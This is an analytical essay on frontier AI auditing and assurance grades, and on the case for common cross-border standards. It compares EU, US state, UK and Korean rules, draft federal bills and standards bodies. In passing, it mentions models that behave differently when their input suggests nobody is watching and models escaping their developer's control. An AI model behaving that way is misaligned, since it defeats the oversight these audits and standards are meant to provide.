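A company might mislead its auditor, and an auditor might be careless or too friendly. California's SB 53 partly addresses the first problem by forbidding frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for the largest developers. But that is roughly the price of one AAL-2 audit and a negligible expense for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

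Customers could impose larger penalties. A government buyer could include a term that ends the contract if the company makes a false statement to an auditor. Insurers could refuse to pay a claim if the company had hidden a known fault.

So far, the main penalty for auditors who do bad work is a damaged reputation, which only deters them if outsiders can tell good work from bad. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can judge the evaluators' work. Redactions limit this, although readers of METR's November assessment can at least tell which claims they have to take on trust.

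If auditors had to pay for the harm they failed to prevent, the most dangerous models would have the fewest willing auditors. Suppose an auditor earns $500,000 for an audit, and there is a 0.1% chance that a court will later hold it responsible for $1 billion of damage. The expected cost is $1 million, twice the fee, so a sensible auditor would turn the work down. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. Careless auditors would still be liable, and identifying them again requires a written standard of good practice.

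Gyges's main point about METR applies here too. Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. METR can publish a critical review, but it can't stop a release or keep Anthropic from choosing a friendlier evaluator next time.

### Do grades create false confidence?

The main objection to assurance levels is that they would make people trust AI more than the evidence justifies. Buyers would remember the grade and forget its conditions, and companies would learn to satisfy the checklist. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that audits could become a procedural exercise that misses the real dangers if the rules are too rigid, and that companies will shop around for a favourable opinion if they are too loose.

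Defenders of grades can reply that people will rely on AI systems anyway, and that their confidence is more dangerous when nobody states how much of it is justified. A company can say that independent experts evaluated its model whether the experts spent an afternoon with the public version or three months inside the company, but a grade at least forces it to disclose which of these happened.

The case of the French breast implant maker PIP supports the objection. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system, as EU rules required. It made eight announced visits between 1998 and 2008 and never inspected the implants or the company's business records. In 2010 French authorities found that PIP had been using unapproved industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants. A French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, too late to protect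 them. Surgeons who would otherwise have asked what was in the implants were probably worse off with the certificate than without it.

Car crash tests are a more encouraging example. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, rates cars from "poor" to "good". In 2012 it introduced a test in which only the outer front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Of the first 11 cars it tested, all luxury or near-luxury models, only three rated "good" or "acceptable". Makers redesigned their cars to pass. When the institute then ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had done well on the driver's side, only one did well. Makers had clearly designed for the test, as critics of grades predict. But the driver's side had become safer, and the institute could expose the gap and later add a passenger-side rating.

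The crash testers examined the product itself, did not depend on carmakers for money, and changed the test when makers adapted to it. The implant maker paid TÜV Rheinland for its certificate and knew when the inspectors were coming, so it could hide the silicone. An AI grade that the developer paid for, and that was based mainly on documents and announced visits, would be much more like the implant certificate than the crash rating.

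Even a well-designed scheme would need to let auditors decline to give a grade. Auditors of company accounts can decline to express an opinion if they can't get enough evidence. In late 2026, AI auditors could reasonably have graded a narrow claim about whether a company followed its own release rules. But they would often have had to decline to grade a claim about how a model behaves when its input strongly indicates that nobody is monitoring it, because the evidence did not support any level of assurance.

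## How have companies and law firms argued for common standards across borders?

Law firms, trade bodies and AI developers have asked governments for common AI rules since at least 2023. Businesses argue that common standards would lower compliance costs, clarify what counts as reasonable care, ease access to foreign markets, increase buyers' trust, and allow insurers to price risks. They have offered almost no figures for any of these benefits. Research on other industries gives some support to the arguments about trade and trust.

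### What businesses have asked for

Pinsent Masons' *AI safety summit must spur more guidance for businesses now* gives the views of four lawyers at the firm in the week of the UK's November 2023 summit. One of them, Cerys Wyn Davies, wanted the government to "promote harmonised new rules, guidelines or standards globally to help businesses now". The summit was about frontier AI, but the lawyers focused mostly on companies that use AI and how existing laws on data protection, finance and workplace safety apply to them.

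Trade bodies have proposed more specific remedies. ICC wants regional standards to be identical to ISO/IEC standards wherever possible, and suggests that governments could accept compliance with a standard as enough to meet a regulation. *Ethics in Action* (2024), by techUK, a British association of about 1,000 technology companies, argues for a UK approach that is "interoperable" with international standards. This is a weaker request than identical rules, because two countries can keep different rules as long as work done to meet one country's rules also counts in the other.

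*Setting the standards for AI*, a May 2026 magazine article from the International Bar Association, draws on interviews with lawyers, so it can't show how common their opinions are. Robert Dickens of the law firm White & Case said that the new AI laws have "very substantial inconsistencies", although he saw some shared principles emerging. The association's AI task force had already called for "coherent regulation" in 2024, because conflicting rules make work harder for clients and lawyers. It supports the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Sönke Lund, who chairs one of the association's working groups on AI, thinks the treaty is necessary but not sufficient.

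AI developers have mostly campaigned for common rules across American states rather than across countries. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California's governor to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the common parts of the states' frontier AI laws into a federal law and then override the state versions. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines that proposal line by line.

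Anthropic (2026) published its framework eight days after OpenAI's. It proposed that Congress override state laws only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Anthropic wrote the framework mainly for the US government but says that many of its principles apply elsewhere.

### One model in five places

Suppose an American developer with annual revenue above $500 million offers the same frontier model in the EU, the UK, California, New York and South Korea. It follows the Code of Practice in the EU. These are the main AI-specific duties it would face, with the nearest equivalents for the UK:

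| Place | Documents | Testing | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) | Safety framework and a report on each model for the EU's AI Office; technical documentation; public summary of training data | Evaluations of systemic risks, usually including some by outsiders | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| UK (no general AI law) | Data-protection assessment if the use of personal data is high-risk | Voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute | No general AI duty; 72 hours for most personal-data breaches |
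| California (SB 53, since January 2026) | Published safety framework; report on each new model; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Assessments of catastrophic risk; the developer discloses any use of outside evaluators | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | Similar to California's, plus a disclosure statement to a state office | Similar to California's | 72 hours |
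| South Korea (AI Basic Act, since January 2026) | Results of safety measures for the science ministry; labels on AI-generated content; a local representative for large foreign firms | Risk assessment throughout the model's life | A system for monitoring and responding to incidents |

The rules in the EU, California, New York and South Korea overlap heavily. All four expect developers to look for severe risks and explain how they manage them, and a developer could use one set of hacking and biology tests to support all four explanations. New York amended its law to follow California's closely. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that only the modest state proposals, which mirror industry practice, became law. Developers would therefore do much of this work even without the laws.

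The definitions overlap less. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, while California and South Korea use 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have to meet the EU's strictest rules but would fall below the other two thresholds.

The EU and California also define incidents differently. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights, but nobody is hurt. Under the EU Code, the developer has five days to report a serious breach of this kind. California's law counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so officials there might not learn of it. Khan points out that the existing commitments, state laws and EU Code don't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats, so turning them into a common framework would be a substantial project.

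### How much would a common standard save?

None of the business statements shows how much companies lose because laws differ. ICC says that national technical requirements raise compliance costs, and CMS's *AI Assurance*, an article by another law firm, says that organisations can use ISO/IEC 42001 to "achieve cost savings", but neither gives a figure. Before the EU passed its AI Act, the European Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000–330,000 to set one up. That forecast covers compliance with one law, so it doesn't measure the cost of differences between laws.

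Suppose the developer above spends roughly $3 million testing each model and $100,000 turning the results into documents for each of the four places with frontier AI laws, or $3.4 million in total. With a common report, it would spend $100,000 on the report and perhaps $20,000 on each of four local annexes, bringing the total to $3.18 million including the tests. It would save $220,000, which is about 6% of the cost and a trivial amount for a company with $500 million in revenue.

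The savings would be much larger if each of the four places required its own tests. The developer would then pay $12.4 million per model, and a common test method could save it more than $9 million. On these assumptions, a common standard would save more by preventing future duplication than by removing existing duplication. It could also raise costs in some places. If the UK made the common report mandatory, the developer would have to prepare another annex for a country that currently requires none.

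Companies that build AI into regulated products may have more to gain. Even within the EU, a maker of medical devices can face both the AI Act and older product law. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes amendments that require the European Commission to request standards covering both, so that such a company can follow one set. The amendments also put the AI Office in sole charge of systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. A chatbot developer can therefore deal with one supervisor for those systems instead of authorities in up to 27 countries.

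Some legal basis for a common standard already exists. California requires large developers to explain how they incorporate international standards into their safety frameworks. It also lets a state office accept compliance with suitable federal rules in place of the state's own incident reporting. This substitution is much narrower than OpenAI's 2025 proposal, because the developer would still have to give California its other documents.

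### Knowing what counts as reasonable care

Zoe Betts, another of the Pinsent Masons lawyers, noted that UK employers must take all "reasonably practicable" measures to reduce risks at work, including risks from AI. Suppose a warehouse uses AI-controlled forklifts and could spend £20,000 on extra sensors that would prevent one serious injury every ten years. English courts ask whether the cost of a precaution is grossly disproportionate to the risk, but they usually decide this after somebody has been hurt. A standard that required the sensors would give the warehouse a much clearer idea of its duty beforehand.

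This is a good argument for having a standard, but a weaker one for having the same standard everywhere. Courts in London and Los Angeles could read the same document and still reach different conclusions, because they apply different rules on fault and proof. Tom Aries, also of Pinsent Masons, asked whether the programmer, the supplier of the data or the business using the system would be liable for a biased decision. Legislators or judges have to decide that, because a test standard can't.

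Following a common practice doesn't guarantee that a court will find it adequate, either. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

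Companies could ask for immunity, so that anyone who meets the standard can't be sued. Anthropic rejected this idea in June 2026, writing that compliance with a federal regime should not itself protect a company from liability under state law. OpenAI's blueprint also opposed a blanket exemption for severe harms. A federal draft from the same month did include a liability shield, but for auditors, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Clear instructions help both careful companies and accident victims, but immunity would leave some victims without compensation if the standard proved too weak.

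Clear instructions could soon matter more in the United States. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care requires a company to be careful but doesn't specify how many tests to run, so the courts would need another source for those details.

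### Selling in foreign markets

Research on other products supports the trade argument. The economists Julia Schmidt and Walter Steingress found that when countries adopted equivalent product standards, trade in the affected products increased. But they studied trade in goods, and the properties of a plug or a steel pipe are much easier to measure than the behaviour of a chatbot.

Trade law treats goods and services differently. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Exporters can use this rule to argue against a country's own test for an AI-controlled machine. However, the agreement covers only goods. A model that customers use over the internet is probably a service, and the WTO's rules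 on regulating services are looser. An international standard for frontier models would therefore do less by itself to help companies sell abroad than a standard for robots.

Companies can also standardise without an agreement by following the rules of the strictest major market everywhere they operate. The International Bar Association describes this "Brussels Effect", in which EU rules spread because operating in one way is cheaper than operating in several. Lund sees the effect most clearly in Latin America and calls it weakest in the United States and China, where most of the leading models are built. A developer doesn't spread EU rules if it withholds a product from Europe or sells a different version there.

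Some companies present lighter regulation as if it followed from the trade argument. In April 2026 the chief executive of Siemens, Roland Busch, reportedly warned that the company would prioritise investment in the United States and China if the EU didn't ease its rules on industrial AI, with about €1 billion at stake. Busch reasonably complained that industrial AI already faced sector-specific rules. But his threat is evidence that Siemens dislikes the EU's rules, and only weak evidence of whether it would prefer a common standard of the same strictness.

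### Winning buyers' trust

Both ICC and techUK expect standards to increase trust in AI. The best evidence for this comes from ISO 9000, the family of standards that includes ISO 9001. Ann Terlaak and Andrew King found that American factories grew faster after they were certified, especially where buyers had trouble judging suppliers. Better operations didn't explain the growth, so the certificate itself seems to have attracted customers.

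Terlaak and King's finding supports the commercial argument better than the safety argument. Buyers of AI also have trouble judging suppliers, so a recognised certificate would probably increase sales. But if certified companies gain customers without improving much, a company has a reason to get the certificate as cheaply as it can. The certified factories may have been better from the start, so the buyers may have been right to prefer them. A fair test for AI would compare the failures of certified and uncertified systems that do similar work, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

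Small suppliers would benefit most from a certificate that several countries recognise. A bank in Seoul may already trust a famous American developer, but without a certificate it has little reason to trust an unknown company from Estonia.

### Making AI insurable

Businesses have said least about insurance. Neither Pinsent Masons nor the ICC mentions it, although an insurance case for common standards follows from their other arguments. To set prices, an insurer needs to know which customers are riskier. If every customer reports failures in the same format and takes the same tests, the insurer can compare test results with claims after a few years and charge accordingly.

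Insurers can start covering AI without an international standard. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, relying on its own technical assessments. Other insurers have sought permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. A common standard might persuade some of them to cover AI again, but nobody appears to have measured how much it would lower premiums.

A common standard would also leave insurers' largest problem unsolved, which is that one flaw could cause losses at many businesses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay about $100 million a year, and rarely much more or less. If all 10,000 businesses use the same model and one flaw affects them all, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10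 billion in a bad one. A common test could make this worse if every developer designed models to pass it and all the models shared a flaw it didn't check for.

### Who would benefit?

Law firms have mixed interests in a common standard. Morgan Lewis' *The New Rules of AI* (2026) tells businesses that the EU, the UK, the US and the Middle East still take different approaches, and offers them strategic advice on using AI. A common standard would reduce the need for some of this advice, but any new standard also gives lawyers something to explain, so they lose little by supporting one.

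Some of ICC's recommendations would give its business members more influence. It wants governments to put industry-driven international standards ahead of strictly national or regional approaches, and to use funding and tax incentives to help companies take part in standards work. It also criticises participants who use standards projects to advance "their specific public policy or trade interests". This warning is fair, but it applies equally to companies that want weaker requirements.

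Large companies can absorb compliance costs that would put a small one out of business, which gave the European start-ups interviewed by Kilian and colleagues reason to fear them. A common rule doesn't necessarily help, because it can still be expensive to follow. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, began applying one set of rules across the bloc in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites' use of outside technology suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15% within a week. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

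Frontier AI laws mostly avoid this problem by exempting smaller developers. Khan warns that a start-up would still meet a "tollbooth" of audits and evaluations once it grew past the threshold. For a company at a $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue, which seems affordable. The same audit would be much harder to afford under a threshold based only on computing power, since a start-up can spend heavily on training before it earns anything.

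The most serious concern is that a common standard can displace a stricter local one. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal AI law that would have overridden some state laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that these could include the three main state laws on frontier developers, from California, New York and Illinois. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the current floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

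Not all critics of this draft opposed a national standard. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. Timing is also a problem, because OpenAI's plan would rely on tests that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had not yet developed. If Congress overrode the state laws in 2027 and the center finished its tests in 2029, developers would spend two years without working state or federal rules, the kind of gap Khan warned about.

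### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. AI safety advocates criticized it for several days, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The draft let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

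Independent evaluators would check each developer's models and report any imminent risk to the US Commerce Department within 72 hours. The developer could pay them, provided that the fee didn't depend on the result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had developed from their June draft and introduced in July. Hashim found Anthropic's version weaker in several ways:

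- Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model.
- To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators.
- The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from *not* blocking it.
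- Both bills would override the state laws on frontier AI, but Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

The draft would have given the whole country uniform rules while preventing the responsible department from ever writing the standards that evaluators need. Two evaluators could have used different tests and pass marks, and both would have complied. Developers would have saved the cost of dealing with several states, but buyers and insurers would have gained few comparable results.

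Some of the draft's features are easier to defend. Hashim praised its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. Requiring a court order also has a legitimate purpose, since officials could otherwise use a safety power to punish a company for political reasons. Anthropic's June framework had listed court enforcement as one option, but it had also recommended published standards for evaluators and suggested that the government could assign highly rated evaluators at random. The October text included neither idea.

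Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices that wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted in law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the statement and argues that it misses the draft's central problem. Cimino also said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined principles for a broader law that would include testing, auditing and evaluators placed inside companies.

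Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome. A month before the leak, Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was leading the AI race and preparing to go public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to read its proposals closely, but it doesn't show which clauses are wrong. The critics made a stronger case by comparing the text with the FRONTIER Act.

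### Would the arguments hold if someone else made them?

A regulator or a patients' group with no commercial interest could make most of the same arguments. For example, skilled evaluators are scarce. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, so four governments that each wanted a similar assessment would need about 108 person-weeks, or about two years of one person's work. If all four wanted the same information, the evaluators could spend most of that time examining other developers instead.

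Some duplication is useful, however. If one evaluator has a 60% chance of finding a dangerous flaw, adding a second who works independently and has the same chance raises the probability that at least one finds it to 84% (1 − 0.4²). The second test costs the company money but benefits the public. Reporting the same results on a second form does not improve safety. The cost argument is therefore strong for common reports and definitions, but much weaker for letting one test replace all others.

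The arguments about trust and insurance hold only if the standard predicts how AI systems behave. A certificate that doesn't predict this can still bring a company customers, but it doesn't help patients.

None of the five arguments requires the common standard to be weak. A common report costs about the same to prepare whether the limit it describes is strict or lax, and exporters can sell in ten countries under a demanding standard as long as all ten accept it. A company whose main concern is duplication should therefore be willing to accept strict common rules, unless it can explain why a particular requirement's safety benefit doesn't justify its cost. Anthropic's June position came close to this, because it made overriding state laws conditional on a rigorous federal law. The October draft included much of the override without meeting that condition.

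## Who should write the standards, and should they be the same everywhere?

In late 2026 the most practical arrangement is probably for countries to agree on how to measure what AI models can do, while each government sets its own limits. Government AI institutes and international committees could write the measurement methods, which mostly requires expertise. Elected governments should decide how much risk the public bears, because they answer to the public. A strict worldwide limit would protect people better, but no group of countries has come close to agreeing on one.

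### The case against uniform standards

A committee that standardises a method too early can spread a mistake around the world. In the early 2000s the US standards agency NIST encouraged organisations to require complicated passwords and make people change them regularly, and employers and banks in many countries did so. People changed "Summer1!" to "Summer2!", which attackers guess easily. NIST reversed its advice in 2017, but many organisations kept the old rules for years. The same could happen with AI tests. ISO usually takes about three years to write a standard, and *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy paper, notes that committees typically revise standards every five years. A test method could therefore be eight years old when its first scheduled revision begins.

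Waiting to set standards also has disadvantages. In an essay for *G7 France*, a volume on the 2026 Évian summit, Chris Alden of the London School of Economics and a co-author argue that common standards will cause more disruption and meet more resistance as dependence on proprietary technology becomes entrenched. For example, a developer that has logged incidents in its own format for five years would have to convert its records and retrain its staff. The risk of locking in a bad method is a good reason to wait before standardising a particular hacking exercise, but it hardly justifies putting off agreement on what counts as an incident.

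Common standards may also end up only as strict as reluctant countries will accept. An ISO standard needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and it fails if more than a quarter of all votes are negative. The ISO/IEC committee on AI had 39 participating members in August 2024, so if only they voted, ten could block a strict draft. Trade law can make a weak standard more harmful, because exporters could cite the standard to challenge a country's stricter rule for AI-controlled machines.

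The best reply is that a common standard can be a minimum. Bank regulators already work this way. Switzerland, for example, requires its largest banks to hold much more capital than the international minimum. A weak minimum still helps in countries that would otherwise have no rule. It does harm if it replaces stricter rules, as the American drafts on state AI laws could have done, so the standard must explicitly allow countries to go further.

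Different national rules also let countries learn from one another. Around 1960, West Germany, the UK and many other countries allowed the sale of the sedative thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, asked for more evidence and delayed the drug's approval. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, but in very few Americans. If the US and these other countries had relied on a shared decision, many more American children would probably have been harmed.

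This argument is weaker for AI, because a criminal who uses a model in a country with lax rules can attack a hospital in a country with strict ones. Countries also need common definitions to learn from their differences. The EU and California define incidents differently, so if officials saw 40 reports in the EU and 25 in California, they could not tell whether the European rules had uncovered more problems or just counted more kinds of event.

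The hardest objection to answer is that standards bodies make public decisions without a public mandate. A text from CEN and CENELEC can gain legal effect in the EU even though voters did not choose the people who wrote it. The European Ombudsman has asked the Commission to make the process more transparent. ISO and IEC also sell their standards, so people often have to pay to read rules that affect them.

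*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2026) defends voluntary standards from open, consensus-based bodies as the most promising "second-best" approach, given that ideal governance is unattainable. This is a fair defence of letting committees write test methods, which a parliament would probably write badly, but a much weaker defence of letting committees choose the limits.

Governments can also supervise the committees more closely. Hennessy writes in *European standardization in flux* that the EU has robust tactics for interfering in technical standard-setting, but that using them could damage the integrity and legitimacy of the European system. The rules may soon change, because the Commission has proposed a regulation to replace the EU's 2012 law on standardisation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

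### Do companies already set their own standards?

In June 2026 the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone argued that AI providers are setting the standards by which others then measure their systems (Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*). The argument has four premises:

1. AI laws state general requirements, such as accuracy and fairness, and leave the details to others.
2. The responsible bodies have mostly not supplied details that fit current systems.
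3. Companies still have to document that they comply, so they write their own definitions.
4. When a system harms someone, courts and regulators will turn to those documents, because they have nothing else.

If all four are true, a company's internal paperwork becomes the working meaning of the law.

The first premise is sound. The EU's AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, and Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act left the meaning of "high-impact" AI to later regulations. The Canadian bill died because the government ended the parliamentary session in January 2025. Critics had objected to the bill's vague terms, but Cofone's claim that such vagueness killed it is too strong.

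One reason Cofone gives for the second premise is that few people understand both how engineers think about system failures and how lawyers think about responsibility. The AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be both accurate and open to human oversight, but doesn't specify what to do if people can't effectively oversee the most accurate system. Cofone also blames underfunded standards bodies and companies that prefer loose rules.

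This premise has weakened since June. The Commission cited its first AI standard in October, and Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that a draft standard on bias opened for public comment the same month. One of Cofone's American examples is also weaker than it looks. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a hiring test as suspect if its impact ratio, the measure used in New York City's bias audits, is below four-fifths. That check works the same way for a written test and a neural network. The guidelines fit AI less well when an employer has to show that a tool predicts job performance, because the tool may change every month.

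In Europe, the third premise depends on timing. Providers of high-risk systems don't have to certify them until December 2027 at the earliest, so their own definitions have little legal effect for now. Many companies will have to revise those definitions if the official standards are published first.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because courts and regulators can reject a company's own standard. Cofone cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. There was no published standard for error rates that could have forced an early correction, but the Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million under general privacy law for its discriminatory use of data on nationality. Napolitano describes a similar case from 2025, in which the Dutch human rights institute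 and the French equalities regulator both found that Facebook's system for showing job adverts was discriminatory, although no European standard on AI bias existed.

These rulings came only after people had been treated unfairly, which supports Cofone's concern. But they also show that others can overrule a company's initial interpretation of the law.

Cofone's conclusion fits frontier models better than it fits hiring or benefits. The Seoul commitments and the EU's Code of Practice deliberately let developers choose their own criteria for acceptable risk. Researchers have complained more broadly that the EU's framework increasingly turns large technology companies into co-stewards of regulation (CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*).

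Cofone also offers a useful check for any rule, which is whether a regulator can use it to judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. ISO/IEC 42001 fails this check on acceptable risk, because each organisation sets its own limit. A shared hacking test would pass on measurement, even if countries never agreed on a limit. Cofone proposes that lawyers and engineers draft rules together and that research funders support concepts both groups can use. Both proposals seem sensible, but Cofone accepts that neither would close the gap on its own.

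### How much would countries have to agree on?

Suppose a laboratory gives a model 200 attempts to break into a simulated company network, and it succeeds 6 times, or 3%. Countries could cooperate on this result to three different degrees:

| Degree of agreement | What happens to the 3% result | What each government has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| One standard for all | Every country applies the same limit, such as 2%, and refuses the model | Other countries share control over how much risk its public bears |
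| Mutual recognition of test results | Other countries accept the laboratory's figure without repeating the test | It relies on foreign laboratories |
| Shared measurement methods, national thresholds | Norway refuses the model because its limit is 1%, and Canada allows it because its limit is 5% | Its testers use the common method and report results in the common format |

A shared method also has to account for chance. With 6 successes in 200 attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%, so Canada could not be confident that the rate was below its 5% limit. With 60 successes in 2,000 attempts, the range narrows to about 2.3–3.8%, and both countries could decide with some confidence.

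Chemical regulators already combine shared methods with mutual recognition. Since 1981, members of the OECD have had to accept one another's chemical safety data if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its rules on good laboratory practice. A company that tests a pesticide on fish in Japan doesn't have to repeat the test in Germany, but the German government still decides whether to allow the pesticide. The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system saves governments and companies €309 million a year. Some countries outside the OECD, including India and South Africa, have joined the system.

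The chemical system has advantages that AI lacks, because a pesticide stays the same after testing and inspectors can check how a laboratory counts the fish that die in a toxicity test. The Common Criteria countries, which recognise each other's security certificates, narrowed their arrangement partly because deeper evaluations were hard to compare. Countries would therefore do better to start with shared methods, let several laboratories test the same models, and recognise one another's results once the laboratories' figures match.

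This can begin without the United States and China. Testers can download the open-weight models that many Chinese developers publish. To test closed American models, they would need developers' cooperation or legal powers such as those in the AI Act. Mutual recognition could also work among a smaller group, such as the EU, the UK, Japan and Canada. American developers might welcome it even if their government stayed out, because one test would count in several markets.

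A single limit would achieve much less without the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Countries that adopted it could keep a dangerous model out of their own markets, but they could not stop an American or Chinese company from training the model, using it internally or selling it elsewhere. Attackers could still use the model against targets in the countries that had barred it.

### Standards committees and government institutes

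The 2024 paper on AI safety institutes compares three groups of countries that could write standards with the institutes' help. It rates each group on responsiveness (how quickly it can write and revise standards), legitimacy and expertise:

| Members | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the US, the EU, the UK and Japan | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
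| The US and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The ISO/IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

A few like-minded countries with skilled testers can move quickly, but China and poorer countries may not accept a standard they had no part in writing. The ISO/IEC committee includes Brazil, India and Rwanda, but it is slow, and most of its members are general standards organisations without deep expertise in AI. The paper warns that this lack of expertise could let industry capture the committee, and suggests that the government institutes should advise it.

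The ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, seems a poor example of a topic for the group with the least expertise. It is highly technical, and the paper notes that NIST thinks it needs more basic science before anyone standardises it.

Events since 2024 have partly supported the paper. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, which is close to what the paper suggested for the two countries. The Seoul signatories have not agreed on safety thresholds, and the United States now rejects global governance of AI. The other ten signatories still have capable testers but little authority over most of the leading developers.

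Most of the institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff to write standards, according to the paper, and the UK's institute would need a new role. An institute that depends on developers for early access to models may also hesitate to write a test that those developers dislike.

One advantage of the ISO/IEC committee is that it already exists. It had published 31 AI standards by August 2024 and was developing 35 more. But it can't start work on a standard until members propose it. Members also have equal votes but very different national systems for setting standards. Brookings (2024) describes the American approach as industry-led, the European one as co-regulation and the Chinese one as a "supervised dual-track". An American delegate may therefore speak mainly for companies, while a Chinese delegate works under closer state supervision.

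These routes can be combined. For example, the institutes of five or six countries could write a hacking test, use it for a year, fix its faults and then submit it to the ISO/IEC committee. The paper recommends a sequence like this and says its three models are not mutually exclusive.

### Bodies run by the companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes technical reports on how to test and secure frontier models, supports safety research and helps its members share information about threats. Its members know more about frontier models than any standards committee does, so the Forum is a good place to draft test methods. But it doesn't certify models or punish members, and the public has no vote in it, so it shouldn't decide what risk is acceptable.

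Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, according to press reports described in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody has yet explained how it would enforce them.

The companies based the plan on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA is private, but the law requires most firms that trade for the public to join. It can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. The planned AI body would have no government oversight, and so far no law requires anyone to join, so a developer that failed a test could presumably leave.

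The lack of oversight was not entirely the companies' choice. In July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for AI regulation. All three wanted independent testing and a US-led body, but they disagreed about the federal government's role (Constantin, 2026, *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). According to Stan, the companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

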